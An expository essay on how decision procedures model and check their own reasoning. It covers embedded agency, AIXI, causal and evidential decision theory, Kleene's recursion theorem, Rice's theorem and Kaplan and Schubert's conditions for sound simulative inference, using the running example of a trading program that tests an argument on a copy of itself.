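# How decision procedures model themselves and judge their own reasoning

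## Agents that judge their own reasoning, and the terms needed to describe them

In decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions, and its decision procedure is the rule or program it uses to choose an action based on its beliefs and desires. Most work in the field takes the procedure as given and examines what it ought to recommend. A smaller body of work in logic, computability theory and philosophy covers agents that reason about their own procedure. Such an agent may have to decide whether to rely on a line of its own reasoning, meaning a series of steps from premises to a conclusion or a recommended action. One way to decide is to give the reasoning to a copy of itself, or to a weaker sub-agent, and see what conclusion or action results.

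Simulative reasoning means finding out what a reasoner would conclude by running one's own reasoning machinery on that reasoner's premises. For example, a broker might offer a trading program a contract that costs 40 dollars today and pays 100 dollars on Friday if a certain ship has docked by then. The program uses weather reports and the ship's earlier voyages to construct an argument that the deal is good. Before signing, it starts a second run of its own code and gives that copy the argument and everything the argument rests on. The original signs if the copy also signs and the run produces nothing absurd, such as the same argument justifying the purchase of every contract on the market.

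The usefulness of the copy's answer depends in part on whether the copy reasons as the original does. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a paper on agents that can run simulations of one another, treats an AI agent as a decision-making system that can run on a computer and can be simulated faithfully by running a copy of the same computation. On that definition, two runs of a deterministic program must agree if their inputs are the same. But the trading program may give the copy a shorter deadline or half of its memory to save time. It can then only guess how closely this sub-agent resembles it.

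The simulation also has to end, and it will not if the program tries every argument on a copy of itself before acting. The copy runs the same program, so it starts a copy of its own, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant describe a two-agent version in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what goes wrong when a theory places the agent inside the world it reasons about. If each agent runs the other's computation to predict what the other will do, the result is an infinite loop.

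The copy may reach a different answer from the original if it works out that it is a test, because it then has a premise that the original lacks. A copy that takes itself for the original believes that 40 real dollars are at stake.

Even if all of this goes well, the original may not be justified in believing the answer. According to *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), an idealized truthful machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself but cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would also know that it was truthful itself, which versions of Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting a second agent's judgement about one action, which already leads to a paradox, from affirming in advance every such judgement that agent might make, which is harder. To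 have this one contract checked, the trading program need only accept a single judgement, but to let copies trade on its behalf, it must affirm all their judgements in advance.

### An agent inside the world it reasons about

None of these questions would arise for an agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

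The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so neither it nor a copy of it can appear in any environment it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist", meaning that it reasons as if nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy.

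Emmy, the other character, lives in the world she is trying to change. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means to call that action better than the others. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) states the difficulty for programs. A deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so evaluating any other action requires describing a world in which the procedure, a deterministic part of that world, does something it does not actually do.

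Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an embedded agent, with the warning that they overlap:

- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- it consists of the same kind of parts as its environment.

The trading program has all four. Its decision to sign may come out in more than one place, since the copy computes it too, and a broker with access to the machine could read it there first. The program shares its hardware with the copy, so the check uses up time in which the offer may lapse. It can respond to a bad result by rewriting the rule that produced the argument. And it cannot model the world in full detail, because the world includes the program, and a fully detailed model of the program would be as big as the program itself. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its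 own head". A program can still hold its own source code, which may be quite short, but it cannot hold a complete running picture of itself and its surroundings on top of everything else it has to store.

Recent formal work tries to include the agent in its own model of the world by having it predict its own actions along with everything else. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) distinguish an environment, which leaves the agent out, from a universe, which contains both the agent and its environment. Their agents hold beliefs about universes, so they are uncertain about themselves in the same way as they are uncertain about their environment. What such an agent learns about its own behaviour is therefore also evidence about agents that resemble it, including copies, whether the resemblance comes from a common origin (two runs of one model,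 for instance) or from separately reaching similar solutions to a similar task.

An agent cannot simply add its own actions to the list of things it predicts and expect the old guarantees to carry over. Wyeth and Hutter studied perhaps the most direct version of this change, which they call joint AIXI. It uses the universal mixture over computable hypotheses to explain actions and observations by the same rules. Even in an environment where each observation just repeats the preceding action, there are sequences of actions for which the mixture never reliably learns the pattern. Rescaling the mixture into a proper probability measure restores learning in deterministic environments. The negative result is a worst case in which an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

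### Knowing one's program, one's mind and one's place

A self-model is any description an agent has of itself. It can be right about some things and wrong about others. Three of these things matter for the deal: the agent's program, its beliefs and desires, and which run of the program it is.

Knowledge of one's own program is the easiest kind of self-knowledge to make exact. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, shows that a program can obtain and use its own full text. However, having this knowledge may mean giving up other self-knowledge. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) constructs an idealized machine that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that everything it knows is true, although it is. The logician Timothy Carlson had earlier shown that a machine can know that its knowledge is true, and that it runs some program, without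 knowing which one. The trading program can start a copy of itself without having its own text, since an operating system can duplicate a running process, but it needs some knowledge of its program to be sure that the new process is a copy.

An agent that has its own source code may still not know what it believes or wants, because those are consequences of the code and of the data it has taken in, and working them out may take more computation than it has available. Standard Bayesian theory skips this step by assuming that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent, given its own source code, would also know its own next action. People have no source code to consult, and they can be wrong about their attitudes in simpler ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who trusts her therapist and believes him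 when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate therefore has a false belief about her own attitude and also fails to notice the attitude she really has. Few philosophers today, if any, hold that people are infallible about all their mental states.

The same entry reviews experimental evidence for a related weakness. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people in one study explained their preference for a product by its quality, although the products were all alike and their relative positions seemed to drive the choice. Wilson later restricted the conclusion to unconscious influences on a decision, and granted that people have privileged access to the causes of responses that their conscious selves produce. Even this narrower claim is a problem for the deal, because if the trading program has misidentified what causes it to sign, the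 argument it gives the copy is not the reasoning it is acting on.

An agent can also know its program and its attitudes without knowing its own place in the world. Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe that he himself was making the mess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives a purer example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which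 of the two he is.

Two runs of the trading program can be in the same position as the gods. Both have the same source code, the same beliefs about the ship and the same desire for money, and both may know that exactly two runs exist. Neither can tell from this whether its own signature will bind anyone. For the check, accurate self-knowledge means true beliefs on all three counts.

### Credence and expected utility

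A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, a paper about a man who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, gives the example of being unsure which of two teams won the 1955 World Series but leaning towards one of them. An agent can have credences about the ship and about which run of the program the agent itself is.

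An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the trading program's utility equals its net gain in dollars, and its credence that the ship will dock in time is 0.6. Signing brings a net gain of $60 if the ship docks in time and a loss of $40 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (−40), or 20.

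That sum used one credence about the ship, without asking whether signing makes any difference to it. In general the weights must depend on the act, and there are two accounts of how. Write A for the act, Sᵢ for the possible states of the world, Cr for credence and U for utility. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given the act:

Evidential expected utility of A = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

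Causal decision theory weighs it by what the act would bring about, with A > Sᵢ standing for "if the agent were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain":

Causal expected utility of A = Σᵢ Cr(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal formula in a 1972 letter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis later offered versions that drop its conditionals and include the causal facts in the description of the states. The versions agree whenever their background assumptions hold. The evidential formula needs only ordinary conditional probability, which is undefined unless the agent gives nonzero credence to doing A.

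The two formulas can give different results because one event may be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, but the first toss does not affect the second. The deal would be a similar case if the broker had run a copy of the trading program last night and used what it did to decide whether to name a sound ship or a leaking one in the contract. The program's signature today would then be evidence about the ship but would not affect it.

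Philosophers disagree about which formula a rational agent should follow, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports more than fifty years of debate without a consensus. Defenders of the causal formula say that a choice should aim to produce good outcomes, not just evidence of them. Defenders of the evidential formula can point out that conditional probability is far better understood than causation. Meulemans and colleagues add that an embedded agent, which shares its world with similar reasoners, ignores information if it treats its own choice as independent of theirs. Soares and Fallenstein reject both formulas as a full account of good decisions. In their view, the evidential formula lets an agent pay for evidence of a good outcome that the payment does not help cause, while the causal formula holds a copy's action fixed as the agent varies its own, even though the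 two actions cannot differ.

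## How a program can hold a complete description of itself

To examine its own reasoning, the trading program needs a description of whatever does the reasoning, and the most complete one available is its own program text. An old argument casts doubt on whether a program can have a complete description of itself. If a map shows everything in a country, including the furniture, and lies on a table in that country, it has to show the table and the map on it. That smaller map has to show a still smaller one, and so on without end.

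In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case applies the objection to machines. A machine that contains a complete model of itself must also contain a model of that model, and so on, and a finite machine has no room for them all. Case accepts this argument but points out that it rules out only a model inside the machine. He imagines a robot with a transparent front that faces a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its whole mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board piece by piece, correcting for the mirror's reversal. It can then apply any of its built-in procedures to what is on the board, including this complete description of itself.

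The copy on the board describes the robot but not the board, so it does not have to describe itself. Similarly, a map of the country would not have to show itself if it were kept abroad.

A program usually has nothing like a mirror in which to inspect itself. *Machine Self-Reference*, Case's web page, compares the method a program can use instead to the way single-celled organisms replicate. David Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, recalls that people in the last century argued that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself. The mathematician John von Neumann answered them by using a similar method to design a self-copying machine in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules.

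His machine carries a blueprint of everything in it except the blueprint. It first follows the blueprint to build a second machine, which has no blueprint yet. Then it copies the blueprint without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine both follows the blueprint and copies it, the blueprint never has to contain a description of itself. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) describes a similar pairing in DNA, where each strand enables the production of a copy of the other, and in computing, where every active program has a passive counterpart in the string of characters that encodes it.

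### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved the corresponding theorem about programs in the 1930s. Wolpert considers von Neumann's proof essentially the same as Kleene's and finds it hard to imagine that von Neumann did not know Kleene's proof.

The theorem concerns any task that a program can carry out on two things, a program text and an input. Let A be a program for such a task. Then there is a program R such that, for every input w,

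R(w) = A(R, w)

The equation means that R performs the task on its own text. It also means that if A runs forever on R and w, then R runs forever on w. For the trading program, A might take a program and an offer, start a second run of that program on the argument for the offer, and report the output. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program does this with its own text.

Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives a proof that takes four steps.

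1. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and prints the text of a new program. On an input w, the new program first runs M on M's own text and calls the result r. It then runs A on r and w.
2. F only writes text and never runs M, so F always finishes.
3. Run F on the text of F, and call the program that it prints R. By step 1, with F in the place of M, R does the following on an input w: it runs F on F's own text, calls the result r, and then runs A on r and w.
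4. Running F on F's own text produces R, as step 3 has just shown. So r is the text of R, and R does on w whatever A does on R and w.

R contains the text of F and a recipe for making R out of it. It could not contain its own full text as well, because that text would then be longer than itself. As Fenner points out, no machine starts with its own description on its tape, so R obtains one during the first part of its run. This takes little time. According to Case, in any natural programming system with an efficient way of numbering programs, the running time of R grows only in proportion to the length of A plus the running time of A.

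The simplest case is a program that prints its own text. Here, A is the task "print the program you receive". In the following pseudo-code, a plus sign joins two pieces of text, and `quoted(t)` is the text t with double quotation marks around it.

```
t = "print('t = ' + quoted(t) + newline + t)"
print('t = ' + quoted(t) + newline + t)
```

The first line stores the text of the second line under the name t. The second line prints "t = " followed by t in quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. It then prints a line break and t without quotation marks, which reproduces the second line. The stored text plays the same role as von Neumann's blueprint, because the program copies it once as a quotation and once as the instruction it describes.

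A small change turns this into a program that does something else with its text:

```
t = "me = 't = ' + quoted(t) + newline + t; examine(me, offer)"
me = 't = ' + quoted(t) + newline + t; examine(me, offer)
```

Here `me` is the full text of the two lines, and `examine` can be any procedure the language provides. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives both the self-printing program and von Neumann's machine from Kleene's theorem by changing the task. The task is to print the description in the first case and to build a machine from it in the second.

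A program can also use its text to recognise itself, outputting 1 if a given text matches its own and 0 if it does not. It can also run itself on a smaller input. To compute the factorial of n, for example, it runs itself on n − 1 and multiplies the result by n. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that this gives recursion even to Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, which have no recursive instructions. The logician Raymond Smullyan extended the theorem to pairs of programs. For any two tasks, there are two programs that carry them out, each with access to its own text and the other's.

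### What a program gains from having its own text

Case and Moelius (2011) say that a program has "usable self-knowledge" if it copies itself and then uses the copy in some task. Case and his students Greg Riccardi, Jim Royer and Samuel Moelius have tried to work out mathematically what such knowledge is good for. The question is hard to study in everyday programming languages because Kleene's theorem always holds there, so Case considers artificial programming systems in which the theorem fails. Some of these still have a program for every computable function, so self-reference does not extend what a language can compute.

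A theorem by Hartley Rogers, closely related to Kleene's, states that for every computable transformation of programs, some program behaves exactly as its transformed version does. Fenner derives each theorem from the other for Turing machines and remarks that some authors confuse the two. But *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) reports that Riccardi found programming systems that have Rogers's fixed points but not Kleene's. Moelius compared the versions in detail in his thesis and concluded that Kleene's is more natural and general.

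Royer's result concerns control structures, which are ways of making a program out of other programs. If-then-else, for example, takes a test and two programs and makes a program that runs one or the other depending on the test. Kleene's theorem supplies another, self-reference, which makes R out of A. Royer proved that neither is enough to build the other, but that the two together are enough to build any control structure. A system that lacks one of them may still have a program for every computable function, but it has no general method for assembling certain programs from their parts.

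Royer's result relies on the constructive form of Kleene's theorem, in which an algorithm turns any A into a matching R, as in the proof above. In a weaker form, R exists for every A, but there may be no algorithm for finding it. Case and Moelius show that if-then-else does not complement the weaker form in this way, and neither does any other control structure whose effect depends only on what its component programs compute. They found some control structures that do, but the effect of these also depends on how the component programs are written.

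Case argues that self-knowledge helps with writing short programs and with winning games, and one of his examples illustrates both. For any computable function H, however fast it grows, there is a program R that answers yes to more than H(s) numbers, but only finitely many, where s is R's own size. R works out s from its text, computes H(s), and answers yes only to the H(s) + 1 numbers from 0 to H(s). If H grows fast enough, R is far too small to hold a list of them. Case treats this as a game in which one player picks H and the other replies with R. In an ordinary programming language, the second player could also win without self-reference by writing a large enough number into the program, so self-knowledge mainly makes the proof shorter here.

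Case also mentions experiments reported in *Science* in which robots that modelled themselves could compensate for damage to their ability to move. He suggests that human self-reflection may have evolved for similar reasons, because compact brains and success at surviving were advantages. The theorems are not evidence for or against this analogy.

### Having the code without knowing what it will do

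Case calls a program's text, like a machine's wiring diagram, a low-level self-model. A higher-level self-model describes behaviour. His example for a machine is "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function", and his example for a person is being grumpy on 85% of mornings. He regards the low-level model as more basic because a machine with a correct and powerful mathematical theory may be able to prove higher-level facts from its own text. One such fact about the trading program would be that it never pays more than 100 dollars for a contract. But no method can extract such facts from every program's text, and Kleene's theorem gives a quick proof of this.

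Suppose the broker has a predictor, a program D that takes the text of any trading program and any offer, always finishes, and correctly predicts whether that program will sign. We can then write a trading program R that obtains its own text and runs D on that text and the offer. R refuses if D predicts that it will sign, and signs if D predicts that it will not. D is therefore wrong about R on every offer, so the broker cannot have such a predictor. Case uses the same construction to prove Turing's 1936 theorem that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. His program runs forever if it is predicted to halt, and halts if it is predicted to run forever.

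R can make D wrong only if it can run D to the end and still have time to act. If R has to answer within a minute and D takes an hour, D can be right about R by running R in full. D may also be right about most programs that nobody wrote to contradict it. Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by randomizing where a definite answer would be false.

R could try to do without the predictor by running itself on the same offer and doing the opposite of the result. Fenner sets a version of this as an exercise. The program cannot accept, because its run of itself would also have accepted, and it would then have rejected. It cannot reject for the same reason, so it runs forever.

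Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the impossibility from halting to almost every question about a program's behaviour. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so two programs that always give the same results either both have it or both lack it. If some programs have a behavioural property and others do not, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

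We can also prove this with a self-referring program. Suppose D decides the property. Choose one program that has the property and one that lacks it. Let R obtain its own text and run D on it. If D classifies R as having the property, R then behaves like the program that lacks it. Otherwise, R behaves like the program that has it, so D is wrong about R either way.

The trading program can recognise its own text, but it has no general method for recognising a differently written program that does the same job. This matters if somebody gives it a sub-agent and claims that the two always make the same decisions. Making a smaller copy of itself to save memory is difficult for a related reason. Fenner shows that no algorithm can find, for every program, the shortest one that does the same thing. If there were such an algorithm, a program R could use it to list shortest programs until it reached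 one longer than R's own text, and then behave like that program. R would then do the same thing as the listed program but be shorter, so the listed program could not be the shortest.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it can still be possible to prove facts about a particular program. For example, a trading program whose only instruction is to refuse every offer never overpays. The theorem also does not cover features of a program's text, such as its length, or what the program does in its first thousand steps, which anyone can find out by running it that long. A designer who wants an agent to work out facts about its own behaviour can write it so that those facts are easy to prove.

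Even so, proof has limits. Fenner describes a program that searches through every proof in some formal system of mathematics for one showing that the program itself runs forever, and halts if it finds one. If the system proves only truths, the search never succeeds, because finding such a proof would make the program halt and the proven statement false. So the program runs forever, but the system cannot prove that it does. Someone entitled to assume that the system proves only truths can still conclude that the program runs forever.

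### A computer that simulates its own universe

Wolpert uses Kleene's theorem to study whether a computer could calculate the future of a universe that contains it. In his model, the universe is divided into the computer and everything else, and it changes in discrete steps by deterministic rules. He assumes that an ordinary computer program could calculate any later state of this universe from its starting state, and that the computer inside it can run any program, with memory that grows as needed. He does not claim that either assumption holds in our universe.

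The map's endless series seems to return here, because the computer has to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. A second difficulty is that the program has to produce the correct prediction, but that prediction depends on which program is running, since the program affects the computer's later state. Someone choosing the right program would apparently have to know the prediction already.

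Kleene's theorem deals with this circle directly. Fix a time t in the future. Let g(w, n) be the complete state of the universe at time t if the computer starts with program n and its surroundings start in state w. By the first assumption, some program can calculate g, and g takes exactly what Kleene's theorem requires, a program and an input. So there is a program n\* such that, for every w,

n\*(w) = g(w, n\*)

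If the computer is loaded with n\* and given the state of its surroundings, then by the second assumption it will calculate and print the state of the whole universe at time t, including its own state at that time. Wolpert calls this the self-simulation lemma. The same program works for every starting state of the surroundings, but a different t will generally need a different program. An algorithm can find the right program from t and the laws of the universe. The computer always finishes later than t.

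Wolpert acknowledges that some ways of meeting these conditions look like cheating. The computer could wait until time t and copy down what it observes, which he rules out by requiring that it be cut off from its surroundings soon after the start. But a computer that is cut off could still spend the time until t just counting steps, leaving the rest of its memory unchanged. Its own state at time t would then be trivial to write down, and it could work out the state of everything else afterwards. A computer can therefore satisfy the lemma without simulating itself doing any difficult reasoning.

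Von Neumann's machine releases its copy, which then operates separately, whereas the computer in Wolpert's lemma runs the simulated version of itself as part of its own calculation. It still has to run n\* to compute what the universe will be like at time t, because the text of n\* alone does not give the answer. Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem to show that many general questions about which universes can simulate which others, or themselves, are undecidable.

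## Testing a line of reasoning by running it in a copy

Finding out what a reasoner would conclude from certain premises usually requires carrying out the reasoning, just as Wolpert's computer has to run its program. Simulative reasoning does this in four steps. The target is the reasoner whose conclusion is in question, which may be another agent or the program running the simulation.

1. Start a fresh copy of one's own reasoning machinery, containing nothing that one has learned.
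2. Give the copy the target's premises as though they were facts.
3. Let it draw conclusions in its ordinary way.
4. Read off the result and record that the target would conclude it, without adopting it oneself.

Barnden gives an example in *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system holds three statements about Xavier: Xavier believes that Mike is tall, Xavier believes that Sue is short if Mike is tall, and Xavier believes that Sue is clever if she is short. The system removes "Xavier believes that" from each statement, treats what remains as temporary facts, and infers that Sue is clever. It then puts "Xavier believes that" in front of the result. Apart from removing and restoring those words, the system reasons as it would to reach its own conclusion about Sue.

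The system must keep the temporary facts apart from its real beliefs. When Barnden's daughter was two or three, she liked to imagine hippopotamuses leaping onto the family car, but after a while she would forget she was pretending and become afraid. The philosophers Stich and Nichols objected that this separation requires a far from trivial mechanism, so simulation may be no simpler than its rivals. Barnden replied that programmers had already built such a mechanism into working AI systems without great difficulty.

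Step 4 also assumes that the target reasons the way the copy does. Maida, Wainer and Cho make this assumption explicit by reducing reasoning about beliefs to introspection and analogy. A reasoner observes how its own beliefs work and assumes that another reasoner's beliefs work the same way.

### Simulation compared with an explicit theory

The alternative is to reason from a theory of how the target thinks. Philosophers have long debated whether people understand one another by simulating each other's thinking ("simulation theory") or by applying a theory of how others think ("theory-theory"). Barnden compares how much computation each method requires.

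The theory that needs the least computation has rules such as this one: if A believes P, and A believes that if P then Q, conclude that A believes Q. Two applications are enough to show that Xavier believes Sue is clever. But every application has to handle the "Xavier believes that" in each statement, whereas a simulation handles it only at the start and the end, so simulation saves more work on longer chains of inference.

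A more explicit theory states the same regularity as an axiom about believers:

bel(A, P) ⇒ (bel(A, P ⇒ Q) ⇒ bel(A, Q))

The system must now combine the axiom with Xavier's first belief, and then combine the result with his second. Each step of Xavier's reasoning therefore takes two steps in the theory, each requiring at least as much work as the original, and the work at least doubles again with each further level of beliefs about beliefs. The axiom is also too strong, because it implies that Xavier believes everything that follows from his beliefs by such steps.

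A theory of reasoning has to describe more than rules of inference, because two reasoners with the same rules can reach different conclusions if one follows up a promising step and the other gives up early. A simulation makes these choices as it runs, so they don't need a separate description. If the system learns a better way to reason, its simulations change too, while a theory has to be corrected separately. Barnden adds that a system unsure whether Xavier ever put his beliefs together can still run the simulation with ordinary logic and apply the doubt to the result.

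Such doubts can come from specific knowledge of the target. If somebody says that Xavier has not connected two ideas, Xavier has probably not drawn the conclusion that follows from them, even if the simulation does. ATT-Meta, a language-understanding system that Barnden was building, therefore treats a simulation's output as a suggestion that commonsense ideas about minds can overrule. A theory also has a clear advantage over simulation when the target reasons differently from the system. The trading program avoids that difficulty when it tests its own argument on an exact copy, as long as the copy gets the same time and memory.

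### Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine

Barnden's comparison covers efficiency but not when the conclusions are correct. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000) gives conditions under which simulation never attributes a belief that the target lacks.

On one definition, an agent believes only what it can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people asked whether 12 is prime answer at once and would say they have long known the answer. Asked about 97, they have to work it out, so on this definition they did not believe the answer beforehand. In the standard "possible worlds" model, by contrast, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however hard it is to discover.

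In their model, each agent has a belief machine with a set of possible states, an initial state S₀ and two computable functions:

- ASK(S, φ) returns yes or no, according to whether a machine in state S believes the sentence φ. It must always finish.
- TELL(S, φ) returns the state that the machine enters when it receives φ in state S. The machine may reject φ.

The belief set of a state contains every sentence for which ASK returns yes. This definition does not depend on how the machine works internally, so the machine may store its information as maps or diagrams. Kaplan and Schubert assume that all agents have functionally identical machines, so two agents' beliefs differ only because they have learned different things.

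The rule of simulative inference can then be stated exactly, using TELL(S₀, φ₁, …, φₙ) for the state of a fresh machine after it has received the sentences φ₁ to φₙ in turn.

If agent α believes φ₁, …, φₙ, and ASK(TELL(S₀, φ₁, …, φₙ), ψ) = yes, then α believes ψ.

An observer usually knows only some of α's beliefs, and the fresh copy has only those. The missing beliefs might have prevented α from concluding ψ, so Kaplan and Schubert place three constraints on the machine. They call a sequence of sentences "monotonically acceptable" if the machine comes to believe each one as it arrives and never loses an earlier belief.

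- **Closure.** If the machine already believes φ, receiving φ does not change its belief set.
- **Finite basis.** For every state, some finite, monotonically acceptable sequence takes a fresh machine to a state with the same belief set.
- **Commutativity.** If a sequence is monotonically acceptable, so is every reordering of it, and every order produces the same belief set.

The proof that the rule is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, uses each constraint once.

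1. By finite basis, there is a sequence χ₁, …, χₘ that gives a fresh machine exactly α's beliefs.
2. These include φ₁, …, φₙ. By closure, the machine can receive φ₁, …, φₙ after the χ sentences without any change in its belief set.
3. By commutativity, it would have ended with the same beliefs if it had received φ₁, …, φₙ first and the χ sentences afterwards, and it would have lost no belief along the way.
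4. After φ₁, …, φₙ alone, the machine believed ψ. It did not lose ψ when the χ sentences arrived, so ψ is among α's beliefs.

The same constraints justify a negative rule. If a fresh machine receives φ₁, …, φₙ and ends up not believing one of them, no agent believes them all at once. The trading program could use this rule to discover that no agent with its machinery can believe all the premises of an argument at once.

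Kaplan and Schubert need a fourth constraint, monotonicity under substitution, for a step in which the observer invents a name. An observer who knows that α believes some particular ship to be sound, without knowing which, may want to call the ship K and reason from there. This is safe only if the machine does not treat the name K specially. The constraint requires infinitely many names that get no special treatment. If the machine draws a conclusion from sentences about K, it must draw the corresponding conclusion when another term replaces K throughout, as long as the new sentences are monotonically acceptable. If it cannot believe all the sentences about K together, it cannot believe them all after the replacement either. A machine that can believe things about one particular ship and about no other would violate the constraint.

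The constraints still allow a machine to drop statements it has accepted. Kaplan and Schubert describe one that keeps a list of its accepted statements in the order it learned them. If a new statement contradicts the list, the machine removes enough of the conflicting statements to clear the contradiction, by a rule that favours keeping recent ones, and then adds the new statement. This machine satisfies the first three constraints, so simulation is sound for it.

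### Reasoners for which the rule fails

Closure fails for a reasoner that stops early. Suppose that a sub-agent, to save time, takes only one step of inference from what it has received. It receives three sentences: the ship left on Monday, if it left on Monday it will dock by Friday, and if it docks by Friday the contract will pay. It concludes that the ship will dock by Friday and stops. An observer who knows that the sub-agent believes this conclusion and the third sentence gives both to a fresh copy. The copy takes its one step and concludes that the contract will pay, which the sub-agent does not believe. The copy got further because it started from a conclusion that the sub-agent had used its one step to reach. Kaplan and Schubert mention a different kind of simulation, due to Haas, that does not require closure, but the observer must also know that the target has considered the question.

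Finite basis fails for a reasoner that notices its own ignorance. One such reasoner is a machine that believes only the sentences it has received, except that when asked whether it lacks a belief, it queries itself about that belief and answers yes if the result is no. Kaplan and Schubert call this negative introspection. Suppose that α has learned that the ship left on Monday and that a storm is coming, but the observer knows of only the first belief. A fresh copy that receives only the first sentence will answer yes to "I do not believe that a storm is coming". The rule then attributes this belief to α, who does not have it.

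The failure is hard to avoid because, under finite basis, every belief of a fresh machine must survive in every later state. A fresh machine with negative introspection believes that it has no belief about the storm, so it would have to keep believing this after learning of the storm. Positive introspection, which is believing that one has the beliefs one does have, doesn't cause this problem. Both kinds of introspection require a special term for "me", because a belief machine only manipulates sentences and cannot find out which names refer to itself.

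The rule also fails for most everyday reasoning, because people draw conclusions that they would withdraw if they learned more. Suppose the trading program assumes ships arrive on schedule unless it has information to the contrary. When it learns that the ship left on Monday, it concludes that the ship will dock by Friday. If it then learns that the engine has failed, it withdraws this conclusion. An observer who knows only that the program believes the ship left on Monday will run a copy, get the answer that the ship will dock by Friday, and wrongly conclude that the program still believes this.

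This case violates commutativity. If the program learns of the departure first, it drops its belief about Friday when it learns about the engine, so that order is not monotonically acceptable. In the other order, it never forms that belief, so it has none to drop. A machine for which no order is monotonically acceptable might preserve commutativity, but then no suitable sequence would lead to the final state, and finite basis would fail. Kaplan and Schubert conclude that no machine that withdraws its own unsound conclusions in this way can satisfy both constraints. Their list-keeping machine avoids the problem because it discards only sentences it has received and never makes such guesses.

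Kaplan (1998), in *Simulative Inference About Nonmonotonic Reasoners*, presents a different form of simulative inference that remains sound for some mechanisms of this kind. Kaplan and Schubert report that the same work shows the negative rule is still sound for some machines with negative introspection. If such a machine is also right whenever it believes that it lacks a belief, the negative rule can yield positive conclusions too. Suppose, for contradiction, that α does not believe ψ. By negative introspection, α believes "I do not believe ψ". If a fresh copy cannot hold this sentence together with α's known beliefs, then by the negative rule neither can α, so α must believe ψ.

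This procedure avoids the false attribution in the ship example. An agent that knows about the engine believes both "the ship left on Monday" and "I do not believe that it will dock by Friday", so the negative rule is sound only if a fresh copy can believe both too. It can if it gives up its guess on receiving the second sentence. No contradiction then arises, so the observer attributes nothing. However, the observer also attributes nothing to an agent that knows only about the departure and does expect the ship by Friday.

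### Konolige's deduction model

Kaplan and Schubert compare their model in detail with an earlier one by Konolige, which excludes such reasoners. In Konolige's deduction model, an agent has a set of base beliefs and a set of inference rules, and believes everything it can derive from those beliefs using the rules. The agent need not believe every logical consequence of its base beliefs, since the rules may be too weak to derive them all. Konolige requires each rule to take a fixed, finite number of premises and compute its conclusion from them.

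Simulation is sound for every agent in this model because the model excludes some kinds of agent. Learning can only add a base belief, so an agent that learns something incompatible with its existing beliefs ends up with a contradiction. Negative introspection is impossible because no deduction rule can have the absence of a belief as a premise. Kaplan and Schubert consider it an advantage that their model also covers reasoners for which simulation fails, because a designer can then ask whether a given program is one of them.

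Konolige's model allows some agents that Kaplan and Schubert's excludes. Its deduction structures may have infinitely many base beliefs, or a logically complete set of rules, which makes the belief set uncomputable. Kaplan and Schubert do not consider this an advantage, because no actual program could be such an agent.

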